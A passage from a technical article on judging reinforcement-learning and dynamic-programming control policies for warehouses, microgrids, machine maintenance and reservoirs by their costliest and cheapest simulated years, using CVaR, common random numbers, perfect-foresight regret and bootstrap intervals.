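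The simulator has no supplier failures or sudden shifts in demand, because the factory never runs out and daily demand and delivery times follow fixed normal distributions. TD3's costliest year therefore came from ordinary randomness, perhaps combined with a low starting stock. Hammler and colleagues give low starting stock as an example of an irregular situation.

On the other three networks, TD3 had the lowest worst-year cost of all five methods. On two of them it also had the lowest mean cost, so the method that looked best on average was also best in the worst year. The static rule cost at least a hundred times as much as the best learned policy on the 1 × 11, 2 × 2 and 4 × 2 networks. Its worst years were only 5% to 12% above its mean, so it did badly every year. The most likely cause is that the optimiser failed to find good reorder points, since Hammler and colleagues had tuned every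 method's settings only on the smallest network. These three results are therefore weak evidence that learned policies handle bad years better than a well-tuned rule.

Hammler and colleagues suggest adding a static emergency rule to a learned policy. This could help in a year like TD3's, provided the operator can specify when the rule should take over.

### A microgrid with a mild tail

A learned controller held up better in *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control*, by Nejati Amiri and Guéniat (2026). It manages the solar panels, wind turbines and battery of a village on India's cyclone-prone east coast, deciding each hour how to use the battery and distribute the power. The main measure of its performance is a resilience index, which falls from 1 as demand goes unmet. In this index, a shortage of essential power counts seven times as much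 as an equal shortage for farming, and a shortage for businesses counts twice as much as one for farming.

Nejati Amiri and Guéniat tested the controller in 4,000 nine-day simulations, each with different random changes to the solar and wind output during a 2010 cyclone. The median index was 0.992, the 5% quantile 0.984 and the lowest value 0.973. Weighted shortages were therefore 0.8% of demand in the median run and 2.7% in the worst.

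The comparison between the learned controller and *model predictive control*, which solves an optimisation problem each hour over a forecast horizon, covered only the original cyclone and one altered version. In the altered version, model predictive control scored 0.9989 against the learned controller's 0.9956 and left 16 kWh of demand unmet against 38 kWh. Neither controller cut essential power. The battery's projected life was longer under the learned controller, at 15.9 years against 15.1.

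The 4,000 simulations covered only the learned controller, so it is unknown which controller performs better in the tail. The simulations took about twenty minutes in total, whereas model predictive control can need minutes or hours for a single nine-day run. This speed is a practical advantage for worst-case evaluation because it makes the learned policy easier to test in many bad years.

The mild tail was also found only in variations on one storm, which had supplied part of the training data. Every run began with the battery 80% charged, and no run's average renewable output was more than about 12% below the mean across runs. A longer cyclone, an empty battery or a broken turbine could give a very different result.

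The index can also hide harm because it averages over hours and types of demand. An earlier version of the controller, trained only for resilience, cut 2.8 kWh of essential power on the original cyclone but scored 0.9986. The final version cut no essential power but scored lower, at 0.9961, because it left more business demand unmet.

### Low cost with every machine broken

In industrial maintenance, a policy can have a low average cost and still have failures in every run. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) simulated six machine bearings that wear out at different rates and share one repair crew. Each running bearing costs 1 per step, a service costs 25, and a breakdown costs between 100 and 10,000 depending on the experiment. The paper compared two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, with a planner that searches 20 steps ahead and treats any breakdown as infinitely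 costly. Each algorithm had three training runs and ten evaluation episodes of 8,000 steps.

| Breakdown penalty | DQN cost | DQN breakdowns | PPO cost | PPO breakdowns | Planner cost | Planner breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 | 6.0 | 15,918 | 5.2 | 49,176 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 37,534 | 6.0 | 47,427 | 2.6 | 49,176 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 66,856 | 5.7 | 54,780 | 1.2 | 49,176 | 0 |

In the version where a serviced bearing repeats its original lifetime exactly, the learned policies cost less than the planner at penalties up to 5,000. At a penalty of 10,000, the planner had both lower costs and fewer breakdowns.

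A flaw in the cost function explains DQN's low cost at small penalties. The six bearings' lifetimes add up to 7,534 steps, and adding six penalties of 100 gives exactly DQN's cost of 8,134, so DQN serviced nothing. Each bearing ran until it broke and then added no further cost, because the model doesn't charge for lost production. Nearly all of the planner's 49,176 is the cost of running six bearings, and only about 1,200 is for servicing. Under this cost function, letting every bearing break costs less than the planner's schedule until the penalty reaches about 6,900.

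At 10,000, DQN's neglect was a mistake even by this measure. Lee and colleagues suggest that discounting caused it. DQN multiplies a cost $t$ steps ahead by $0.99^t$, so a breakdown 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its penalty. Discounting cannot be the whole explanation, because the penalty counts almost in full once a bearing is about to break. Servicing the bearing then costs 25 plus at most 100 in discounted running costs until it is nearly worn out again, so a last-minute service is better even under the discounted objective when the penalty is 500 or more. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 also changed little. Lee and colleagues list other possible causes, including poor exploration and errors in the network's estimates.

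Multiplying the breakdown penalty by ten during training did not reliably reduce breakdowns. Forcing the policy to service a bearing whenever any bearing had less than 25% of its life left worked better, though this rule did not specify which one to service. With the rule, PPO had no breakdowns and a cost of 58,846 when the penalty was 5,000, but it still averaged 1.1 breakdowns when the penalty was 10,000.

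The planner has a perfect record because of its hard constraint, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, so the record does not show that planning is inherently safer than learning. Most of the breakdowns happened in ordinary episodes rather than in the tail, so counting them was enough to reveal the problem.

### Bad training runs and bad years

Training can also produce a policy that is bad in every year. Li, Cheng and Han (2026), in *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control*, studied a warehouse that can order cheap deliveries that take four periods or expensive immediate ones. Each unit of unmet demand costs 495 per period. Five PPO training runs that differed only in random seed produced policies costing 21.0, 21.2, 21.3, 56.9 and 13,800 per period. As in the earlier example of ten networks, the median (21.3) does not reflect the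 failed run, but the mean is about 2,790.

Across nine algorithms, 12 of 45 runs on this problem collapsed, which Li and colleagues define as ending above 1,010. On a second version of the problem, with persistent demand and supply disruptions, 24 of 45 collapsed.

The reliability metrics of Chan and colleagues measure these kinds of variation separately. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) applies them to software that defends computer networks. The metrics include the spread between training runs, the CVaR across rollouts, and *dispersion across time*, which measures how much performance fluctuates during training. Dispersion across time is the interquartile range within a sliding window of one run's learning curve, after the trend is removed.

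The interquartile range of the five PPO runs is about 36, which does not reflect the collapse. The CVaR of the worst 20% of runs is 13,800. But five runs are very few for estimating how often collapses happen. Bates and colleagues used 25 training runs for each experiment and evaluated the final policies over 1,000 episodes.

A collapsed run is usually easier to catch than a rare bad year. PPO's failed policy costs about 650 times as much as the median one, so even a short test before installation should reveal it. TD3's costly year in the 2 × 2 warehouse network barely affects the policy's mean. Collapses are more dangerous if the operator retrains automatically, or relies on a published median without testing the specific trained policy to be installed.

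Avoiding collapses can raise the typical cost. Li and colleagues propose a method in which simulated look-ahead guides a separate policy that collects the training data. None of its ten runs from scratch collapsed, but on the simpler problem its median cost was 45.1, over twice PPO's. With disruptions, its median cost of 72.8 was the lowest among the methods compared. The look-ahead required additional simulation, so the methods did not use equal amounts of computation.

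### Does training on CVaR repair the tail?

The obvious remedy for a bad tail is to train on the tail. For the CVaR of the worst share $\alpha$, the standard gradient estimate from a batch of $N$ simulated runs, which Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, take as their starting point, reads, in terms of costs,

$$\nabla\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i\,:\,C_i \ge q} (C_i - q)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

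Here $C_i$ is the cost of run $i$, $q$ is the quantile that separates the worst share of runs from the rest, and the inner sum is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the run's actions more likely. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, in proportion to how far the run's cost exceeds $q$. Runs with costs below $q$ have no effect, so the method discards most of each batch.

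Discarding the runs outside the tail is consistent with the goal, since making a cheap year cheaper does not change the CVaR. But in the maze experiment it threw away the successful runs, and learning stopped because $C_i - q$ was zero for every run in the tail. One known remedy is to train on the mean first and gradually shift towards the tail, but Mead and colleagues point out that training can then get stuck near the policy with the best mean.

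Return capping trains on every run but limits how much credit a good one can earn. Any run that costs less than a chosen level $b$ counts as $b$, so training minimises the mean of $\max(C, b)$. In the hand-worked example, the ten simulated years cost 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 12 and 40 million. With $b = 8$, the first eight all count as 8 and the mean is 11.6. Because 8 is below that mean, training makes the actions in those eight years more likely, whereas the CVaR gradient would give them no weight.

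Mead and colleagues prove that if $b$ is the quantile of the policy with the lowest CVaR, then minimising the capped mean also minimises CVaR. The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev shows why. The capped mean equals

$$b + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - b,\,0)\big],$$

which is their expression for CVaR without the factor $1/\alpha$. For a fixed $b$, removing that factor does not change which policy scores lowest.

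The right value of $b$ is unknown at the start, so Mead and colleagues update it gradually from the current policy's own quantile. They also keep it slightly below the cost of a policy that does nothing, so that successful runs always score better than idle ones and the gradient does not vanish. If $b$ were set too low, training would reward savings in ordinary years, which CVaR ignores. In tests that included a betting game, a route-finding car and a guarded maze, they report better CVaR than the standard methods for the same amount of simulation. Training methods based on extreme-value theory address the same shortage of tail data by modelling the distribution of the largest costs.

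More efficient training does not remove the trade-off between average and worst-case performance. In the betting game, a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean, about 268 tokens, but leaves the player with nothing in 74% of games. A player who always bets a quarter of the current tokens ends with a mean of only about 37, but still averages about 17 in the worst 20% of games.

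In locomotion, Tetteh and Fleming found that the return lost by limiting tail cost varied greatly between tasks. They tested WCSAC, which treats future cost as normally distributed and penalises its estimated CVaR. On HalfCheetah, WCSAC had a CVaR of zero and a return of 2,756, close to OQ-SAC's. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it had a CVaR of 4.5 but a return of −683, while SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only the mean, had a CVaR of 6.1 and a return of 2,909. On Hopper, WCSAC's CVaR was 180, seven times the budget. Tuning may partly explain these results, since they used the same penalty weight for WCSAC on every task but adjusted OQ-SAC's for each one.

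Changing the reward can improve performance in the tail even if training still maximises an average. Bates and colleagues compared detailed rewards, which add up penalties for compromised computers and costly defensive actions, with sparse rewards, which depend only on key outcomes such as a step with no computer compromised. They scored every policy by the number of computers the attacker held, including any the defender recovered before a step ended. Sparse rewards gave better average protection and less severe worst cases when they matched the goal and came up often enough in training.

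## How is a worst-year and best-year analysis carried out?

A CVaR or a worst-year cost measures how expensive a policy's bad years are, but doesn't explain what went wrong in them. To find out, an evaluator runs several policies through the same simulated years, ranks the years by cost, and examines what each policy did in the most and least expensive ones. A literature search found no agreed protocol for this analysis, and no study that reports both the worst and the best years of a learned policy. However, several studies carry out parts of the analysis, and the individual steps are simple.

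### From random inputs to annual costs

The evaluator first chooses the policies, the cost function and the date each year begins. A drought that straddles this date counts as two moderately bad years instead of one very bad one. *Fill-and-Spill* (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024), a study of a Californian reservoir, starts the year in October so that a winter's rain and the following summer's demand fall in the same year.

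The simulation can be one long run or many shorter ones. *InFlow* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026), a study of seasonal water storage, simulates 3,000 runs of four years each and discards the first year of every run as a warm-up, which leaves 9,000 years to score. Without a warm-up, the costs would partly reflect the arbitrary water level at the start. The evaluator can check that a warm-up is long enough by simulating the same weather from a full and from an empty reservoir and seeing when the two levels meet. One year is plausibly long enough for the reservoir in *InFlow*, which holds about five months of average inflow. A reservoir that holds several years of inflow needs a longer warm-up.

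Every policy should face the same rainfall, demand, prices and equipment failures, a method called *common random numbers*. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the costs of two policies in the same year, then

$$\text{Var}(C_A - C_B) = \text{Var}(C_A) + \text{Var}(C_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(C_A, C_B).$$

When the same years have high costs under both policies, the covariance is positive and the difference becomes less noisy. For reservoir policies A and B in the earlier example, sharing the weather lowers the variance of the difference by only 8%, because a drought hardly changes B's cost. If B cost 1,050 in a drought instead of 150, sharing the weather would lower the variance more than 500-fold. Even when the reduction is small, a year-by-year comparison is meaningless without common random numbers, because "year 4" would have different weather under each policy.

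Giving every policy the same random seed may not give them all the same conditions. Suppose the simulator draws a random repair time whenever a pump breaks. If one policy wears out the pump sooner, it uses up an extra random number, and all its later weather differs from the other policy's. It is safer to generate the weather and prices in advance and to give each pump its own stream of random numbers.

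Some learned policies also choose their actions at random, which adds more noise. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026), a study of route advice for emergency managers, avoids this by evaluating the mean of the trained network's action distribution.

An evaluator cannot replay the random inputs on physical equipment. *NFQ2.0* (2025), which trains controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart, warns that the policy with the lowest cost in a single evaluation run is not necessarily the best, because starting conditions and disturbances vary between runs. It recommends retesting the best candidates in a longer evaluation.

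The evaluator then adds up each policy's cost for each year, and also stores the cost components, the actions and the water levels. The water left at the end of the year needs a value, or a policy that empties the reservoir in the last month will appear to have a low cost until the following year. The way leftover water is valued can affect a policy's behaviour as well as its score. Riemer-Sørensen and Rosenlund (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Long Term Hydropower Production Scheduling*, rewarded leftover water only if the reservoir ended the year between 40% and 60% full. On historical data, their trained agent released less water in the second half of the year to collect that reward.

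### Three rankings, three different years

As an example, a town could run its reservoir under either of two policies. A hand-written rule delivers the full demand until the reservoir is empty, while a neural network cuts deliveries early when the level is low for the date. The table gives their costs, in millions, for eight consecutive years simulated with common random numbers.

| Year | Inflow (% of normal) | Rule's cost | Network's cost |
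|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 55 | 20 | 16 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 28 |
| 5 | 105 | 11 | 8 |
| 6 | 95 | 13 | 32 |
| 7 | 130 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| Mean | 96 | 15 | 14 |

Year 3 is the driest, but it begins with a full reservoir. Year 4 is less dry but begins with a depleted one. In year 6, the total inflow is nearly normal, but the rain comes two months late. Which year is "the worst" depends on the ranking:

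| Years ranked by | Worst year | Rule's cost | Network's cost | Network minus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest inflow | 3 | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Rule's cost | 4 | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Network's cost | 6 | 13 | 32 | +19 |

An evaluator who ranks years by inflow or by the rule's cost would conclude that the network handles bad years better, but one who ranks them by the network's cost would conclude the opposite. Another common method compares the policies' maximum costs, here 40 for the rule and 32 for the network. This gives the network an advantage of 8, although the two policies' costs do not differ by 8 in any of these years.

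Ranking years by one policy's cost puts that policy at a disadvantage. Suppose policies A and B are equally good overall but have their mishaps in different years. B will usually look better in A's worst years, and vice versa. Ranking only by the baseline's cost therefore makes the new policy look better than it is. Showing a separate list for each policy, with both policies' costs for every year listed, avoids this problem.

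A measure of how severe external conditions are, such as inflow, favours neither policy, but it may be a poor guide to cost. *Evaluation of 'Dunkelflaute' event detection methods considering grid operators' needs* (2024) tests several such measures on *Dunkelflaute* events, which are spells with little wind or sun. It uses weather from 35 historical years and compares the severity of each event with the unmet demand in a detailed simulation of a future power grid.

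For Germany, residual load (demand minus wind and solar output) was the best predictor of when shortages occur, but it still produced about three errors, either missed or falsely flagged days, for every shortage day it identified correctly. The rank correlation between an event's severity and its unmet demand was only 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Unmet demand in the strongest event ranged from about 700 to nearly 1,400 gigawatt-hours, depending on which power plants and lines failed at the time, which a ranking by weather alone cannot reflect.

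An evaluator can also rank years by their costs in a reference model that is not itself under test. *Using power system modelling outputs to identify weather-induced extreme events* (2023) does this for 40 weather years. It identifies periods of at most two weeks in which the modelled cost of electricity reaches 100 billion euros. The most expensive week of each year ranged from about 40 to 200 billion euros. The modelled cost reflects interactions between weather, demand and storage that a weather index misses, and a two-week window does not depend on when the year begins. But the ranking depends on the equipment in the reference model. For example, a short, severe calm would rank lower in a model with large batteries than in a model without them.

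### Tracing the decisions inside a bad year

Once the evaluator has picked out a year, the stored cost components show where the money went. Suppose the costs in year 6 were as follows, in millions:

| Component | Rule | Network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water shortages | 3 | 24 | +21 |
| Pumping | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Overflow | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 32 | +19 |

The network's extra cost comes entirely from shortages. The next step is to find the date when the two policies' actions diverge. Here, the network cut deliveries in early spring because the reservoir was low for the season, and kept them reduced until the late rain had refilled it. The rule kept delivering and avoided later shortages only because the rain came.

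The evaluator can test this explanation by rerunning the year with the same stored random inputs, using the rule in the spring and the network for the rest of the year. If the cost falls to about 13, the spring cuts caused the loss, and if it stays high, something else did.

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly divides each learned maintenance policy's excess cost over a reference planner into the costs of repairs, inspections, crew mobilisation and the risk of failure. These are expected costs rather than the costs of particular bad years, but a single year's costs can be broken down the same way.

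The study also shows why a policy's actions are worth examining. One of its systems keeps working if any one of its four components works, and the best policies maintain components 1 and 2. One learned policy maintained only component 2. The cost breakdown might show higher risk costs for such a policy, but its actions show that the system has no maintained backup.

### Was the year hard or were the decisions bad?

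A year can be expensive under any policy, and a *perfect-foresight benchmark* shows how expensive it had to be. An optimiser receives the complete record of inflows, prices and failures and computes the cheapest possible plan. The policy's cost minus the benchmark's cost is its *regret* relative to perfect foresight. For the town's reservoir, suppose that the best plan for all eight years together costs 80 million, or 10 million a year. Three of the years look like this:

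| Year | Perfect foresight | Rule's regret | Network's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 23 |

Year 4 was hard, since even the best plan cost 25 million. The network's cost was within 3 million of that, while the rule's decisions added 15 million to it. Year 6 was easy with foresight, so nearly three quarters of the network's cost that year was avoidable in principle.

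The network's regret is negative in year 2 because the benchmark minimises total cost over all eight years, and it incurs a slightly higher cost that year to save water for the drought. A policy can therefore cost less than the benchmark in a single year, but not over the whole period. An alternative is to restart the benchmark each year from the policy's own water level, but each year's regret then excludes the effects of earlier decisions. If a policy emptied the reservoir in year 3, the resulting extra cost in year 4 would not count towards that year's regret.

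Regret also includes losses from not knowing the future, which even an ideal real-world policy would incur. In the spring of year 6, nobody could be sure that the rain would come. If it had failed, the network's cuts might have saved the town from a much worse summer. The cuts were a reasonable precaution, but they count as wasted money when compared with the optimiser's decisions, which are made with hindsight.

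To tell whether poor results come from bad decisions or missing information, an evaluator can add a benchmark that is optimised for the simulator but receives only the information available to the policy. In simulations by Affognon and colleagues, a policy that chose each week's release before that week's inflow was known cost 5.8% more on average than one that chose it afterwards. Policies in a comparison should therefore receive the same information at the same time, or the timing of information could be mistaken for skill.

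Girard (2026), in *Exact value functions and sensitivities for energy storage by fast Legendre transforms*, makes this separation precise for storage policies that repeatedly plan a short window ahead. Such a policy must value the energy left at the end of each window. If it uses the true *cost-to-go*, the lowest achievable future cost from each storage level, the short window causes no loss, and any remaining gap to perfect foresight comes from missing information.

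Perfect-foresight benchmarks can also be quick to compute. Girard's solver takes about 0.0065 seconds for 10,000 hourly steps of a storage device too small to affect market prices. At that rate, 9,000 separate years would take about a minute. Large networks of reservoirs take longer, because the method is fast only when a single storage level is all that carries over from one step to the next.

Other studies use perfect foresight to judge storage policies over longer periods. *Learning a local trading strategy* (2024) tested a learned controller for a grid battery at three Californian sites. The controller earned on average 61% of the profit available with perfect foresight, and its results varied by site, season and random seed. Summer prices included occasional huge spikes, so this percentage does not show whether the controller missed profit mainly in a few extreme hours or a little every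 day. *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (2025) ran a limited-foresight policy through 35 historical weather years, with the same installed equipment in each, and compared its operation with that of a perfect-foresight model.

A learned policy can serve as the benchmark too. *An application of reinforcement learning to residential energy storage under real-time pricing* (2021) trained a separate battery controller for each year and then tested it on the others. Some years offered much more profit than others, so the study divided each controller's profit by the profit of the controller trained on the test year. The result was typically around 94%. This ratio adjusts for years when little profit was available, but it cannot reveal mistakes that all the controllers share. If every controller handles a price spike badly, the ratio can still be close to 100%.

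### What the best years add

The lowest-cost years show whether a policy that protects against bad years costs more in easy ones. Comparing only the worst years of policies A and B would show how much B saves in a drought, but not how much it adds to costs in every ordinary year. The best years also show whether a policy's lower average cost comes only from easy conditions, as A's does.

For a fixed division of the years into groups, the difference in mean cost is

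$$\overline{C}_{\text{network}} - \overline{C}_{\text{rule}} = \sum_g w_g\, d_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of years in group $g$ and $d_g$ is the average difference within it. Over the town's eight years, the network saves 11 million in the five years with at least normal inflow and 16 million in the two dry years. It loses 19 million in year 6. Its overall saving of 8 million therefore does not depend on easy years alone, and the main thing to repair is its response to late rain.

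As with the worst years, the analysis must use the same list of best years for both policies. The single lowest-cost year is often uninformative, because any sensible policy meets all demand at almost no cost in a very wet year. An average over the lowest-cost tenth of years is more useful.

Unusually cheap years can also reveal flaws in the simulator. In the bearing-maintenance study, the simulator did not charge for lost production, and an evaluator who traced the cheapest runs would have noticed that they contained no maintenance. A year can also be cheap because the policy used up water that it needed later, so the evaluator should report the following year's cost as well.

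### A seasonal reservoir over 9,000 years

*InFlow* is the fullest example of the procedure. Affognon and colleagues simulate a hydropower reservoir in which demand peaks in the season when inflow is lowest. Thermal power plants cover any shortfall $x$ at a cost of $0.5x + x^2$, so one large shortfall costs more than several small ones with the same total. The reservoir is not modelled on a real site, and costs are in normalised units.

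They compare three policies, all computed by a form of dynamic programming. None of them is learned. Every week, each policy chooses the release that minimises the present cost plus a risk-adjusted future cost,

$$\rho_\gamma(V) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma V}\big],$$

where $V$ is the future cost and $\gamma$ sets the degree of caution. At $\gamma = 0$, the formula reduces to the ordinary mean. If $V$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the mean is 0.5, but the risk-adjusted value is about 0.59 at $\gamma = 2$ and 0.67 at $\gamma = 5$. The cautious policies therefore save more water against expensive outcomes.

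The three policies were run on the same 9,000 years of inflow in a *nominal* world, which matches the model used to compute the policies, and in a *stressed* world, where average dry-season inflow is 40% lower. The last column of the table is calculated from the mean and the CVaR.

| World | $\gamma$ | Mean | CVaR of the worst 10% | Worst year | Mean of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 | 0.0749 | 0.3195 | 0.6901 | 0.0477 |
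| Nominal | 2 | 0.0751 | 0.3062 | 0.6736 | 0.0494 |
| Nominal | 5 | 0.0783 | 0.2836 | 0.6433 | 0.0555 |
| Stressed | 0 | 0.1045 | 0.3906 | 0.7358 | 0.0727 |
| Stressed | 2 | 0.1032 | 0.3748 | 0.7161 | 0.0730 |
| Stressed | 5 | 0.1041 | 0.3456 | 0.6909 | 0.0772 |

In the nominal world, the most cautious policy costs 4.6% more on average than the risk-neutral one and lowers the CVaR by 11.2%. Affognon and colleagues do not report best years, but the last column shows that the other nine tenths of years cost 16% more under the cautious policy. For $\gamma = 2$, those years cost only about 3% more, and the overall mean rises by 0.2% while the CVaR falls by 4.2%.

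An operator can use these figures to choose a policy according to how much the tail matters. If the operator minimises the mean plus $\lambda$ times the CVaR, $\gamma = 0$ is the best of the three policies in the nominal world only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.01, so even a small weight on bad years justifies some caution. $\gamma = 2$ is best when $\lambda$ is between about 0.01 and 0.15, and $\gamma = 5$ is best above that.

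To measure the sampling error, Affognon and colleagues use a *paired bootstrap*. They draw 3,000 runs at random with replacement from the original 3,000, keep every policy's costs for each run together, and recompute the differences between policies. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole runs rather than single years is necessary because the three scored years of a run share a reservoir and are not independent. For $\gamma = 5$ minus $\gamma = 0$, the results are:

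| World | Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Mean | +0.00343 | 0.00306 to 0.00381 |
| Nominal | CVaR of the worst 10% | −0.03592 | −0.03773 to −0.03409 |
| Stressed | Mean | −0.00039 | −0.00084 to 0.00005 |
| Stressed | CVaR of the worst 10% | −0.04495 | −0.04641 to −0.04350 |

In the stressed scenario, the cautious policy no longer performs detectably worse on average than the risk-neutral policy, and it still performs better in the tail. The risk-neutral policy is optimal on average only for the inflows it was designed for, and it holds too little water when the dry season is worse than expected.

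The intervals do not cover the worst-year cost, which depends on a single observation and is much less stable than the CVaR. The risk-neutral policy's worst nominal year had a cost of 0.6901. Because the runs used common random numbers, the cautious policy had the same inflows that year, and its cost could not have exceeded 0.6433, its own maximum. Its cost in that year was therefore at least 0.0468 (about 7%) lower.

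Affognon and colleagues also trace how the cautious policy achieves its savings. They calculate the *water value*, which is the reduction in future cost from one more unit of stored water. A policy releases water only while the thermal generation it replaces is worth more than the water value. Caution raises the water value most in the weeks when the reservoir can still fill before a dry season, so the policy stores more then. The proportional effect of caution is smallest during the drought because the shortage has already arrived.

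The solver was given the simulator's inflow probabilities, whereas a neural network would have to learn from samples. The study therefore shows how to evaluate the trade-off but gives no evidence of how a learned policy would perform.

An evaluation of learned policies would also have to account for differences between training runs, which the bootstrap leaves out because it holds the policies fixed. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* trains each PPO policy three times and calculates the average paired cost difference $\Delta$ for each training run. Its 95% interval is

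$$\bar{\Delta} \pm 4.30\, \frac{s_\Delta}{\sqrt{3}},$$

where $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the three differences. The factor of 4.30, instead of the usual 1.96, reflects how little three runs reveal about the spread. When all three policies face the same test scenarios, this interval covers variation in training but not in the choice of scenarios. A study like *InFlow* with learned policies would need to cover both.

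### Folsom Reservoir in the drought of 1987–1992

Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi tested learned policies on a severe drought. They trained four reinforcement-learning algorithms to run Folsom Reservoir, which supplies water and power to the Sacramento area and protects it from floods. The policies choose how much water to release in each month of the record from 1955 to 2020. The reward adds the value of generated power and subtracts the square of any water shortage, along with penalties for breaking operating limits. Because the shortage is squared, a shortage of 100 in one month counts ten times as much as a shortage of 10 in each of ten months.

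The comparison includes the reservoir's historical operation and a *standard operating policy*, which delivers the full demand whenever possible, even if that empties the reservoir. The worst-year shortage is the largest annual shortage, measured as a share of annual demand.

| Policy | Demand delivered, all years | Worst-year shortage | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC19 | 91% | 66% | −426,077 |
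| SAC18 | 91% | 63% | −426,409 |
| TD3 | 91% | 62% | −459,503 |
| DDPG | 91% | 76% | −556,289 |
| Standard operating policy | 97% | 71% | – |
| Historical operation | 90% | 70% | – |

SAC19 has the best cumulative reward, but TD3 has the smallest worst-year shortage, with a cumulative reward about 8% lower. SAC18, a slightly different version of SAC19, comes very close to the best on both measures. DDPG is the worst on both, so its average performance alone was enough to identify it as a poor policy.

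The standard operating policy delivers the most water overall, but its worst year is worse than that of three of the four learned policies. Judging by the published figures, it fell short in roughly 37 of the 780 months, by an average of about 63% of a typical month's demand. SAC19 fell short in roughly 240 months, but by only about 29% on average. The learned policies therefore limit severe shortages by delivering less water in ordinary years. Compared with the standard policy, TD3 withheld an extra 6% of demand over 65 years, which adds up to nearly four years' supply, and reduced the worst annual shortage by 9% of one year's supply. This trade-off is sensible only if large shortages are as harmful as the squared penalty implies.

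Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi identified 1987–1992 as the critical dry period using a five-year moving average of inflow, which ranks periods by the severity of outside conditions. In this case, the largest annual shortages also fell within that period. During the drought, TD3 and both versions of SAC kept the reservoir fuller than the standard policy did. The networks' only inputs are the current storage and the month, so they can respond to a low reservoir but cannot predict a drought, although the researchers describe the learned policies as holding back water in anticipation of low inflow.

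The main weakness of the test is that the drought was also in the training data. The algorithms trained for 30,000 passes over the 65-year historical record, supplemented by a century of synthetic inflows, and the evaluation used the same historical record. The test therefore measures how well the policies fitted a known drought rather than how they would handle a new one. The comparison with historical operation is also uneven, because the real operators coordinated Folsom with other reservoirs to meet needs across the state.

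### Other studies of learned policies

*Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a full comparison, though it scores test profiles rather than years. Its learned agent builds a *scenario tree*, a branching set of possible futures that a risk-averse controller uses to plan. The study compares the agent with conventional tree-building methods on every profile and includes an oracle as a benchmark. The agent had the best CVaR of the worst 10% for every size of forecast set. With the larger sets, its mean profit was no higher than that of the best conventional method, so its advantage there was limited to bad outcomes.

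The agent's lowest profit on any profile was between 308 and 453, depending on the size of the forecast set. A controller that planned for a single average forecast had a lowest profit near or below zero in several cases. According to the study, this is because committing to one forecast occasionally fails badly, while even a few branches provide some protection.

Most other studies report less. The warehouse study by Hammler and colleagues gives the cost of the worst year but not of the best. Riemer-Sørensen and Rosenlund plot their hydropower agent's decisions in five randomly chosen years. These plots show what the agent usually does, but five random years are unlikely to include an extreme one. Their simulator draws each week's price and inflow independently of the week before, so ranking more simulated years would be unlikely to find a drought.

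## How well do simulated years reveal the worst case?

The worst years in the evaluations above came from simulations of different lengths: 65 years for Folsom Reservoir, 1,000 for the warehouse networks and 9,000 for the seasonal reservoir. The worst-year cost depends on the simulation's length as well as the policy, and even a long simulation may not include the event that matters most.

### The worst year grows with the length of the simulation

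Suppose for now that every simulated year is an independent draw from the same annual cost distribution. Among $N$ years, the costliest will usually lie near the level that one year in $N$ exceeds, which is the cost $x$ that solves

$$N \cdot P(C > x) = 1.$$

*Extremes and Records* (2019) uses this condition to find the typical maximum. For an exponential tail, $P(C > x) = e^{-\lambda x}$, the typical maximum is $x = \ln N / \lambda$. For a power-law tail, $P(C > x) = (x_0/x)^b$, it is $x = x_0 N^{1/b}$. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) states that the expected maximum grows in the same way for exponential tails, and *Generative models versus underlying symmetries to explain biological pattern* (2014) states the same for power laws.

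*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the distribution of the maximum. For the worst of $N$ years to cost $x$, one year must cost $x$ and the other $N-1$ must cost no more, so the probability density of the worst year's cost is $N\,p(x)\,[1 - P(C > x)]^{N-1}$, where $p$ is the density of one year's cost. The table applies this formula to two invented policies that both cost 10 million a year on average, one with exponential costs and the other with power-law costs ($b = 2$).

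| Simulated years | Expected worst year, exponential (millions) | Expected worst year, power law (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 28 |
| 100 | 52 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 280 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 886 |

Over ten simulated years, the two policies have nearly the same expected worst-year loss. Each tenfold increase in the length of the simulation then adds about 23 million to the first policy's loss and roughly triples the second's. In a real system this growth eventually stops, because a town cannot lose more than its whole water supply, but the simulation may have to be very long to approach that limit.

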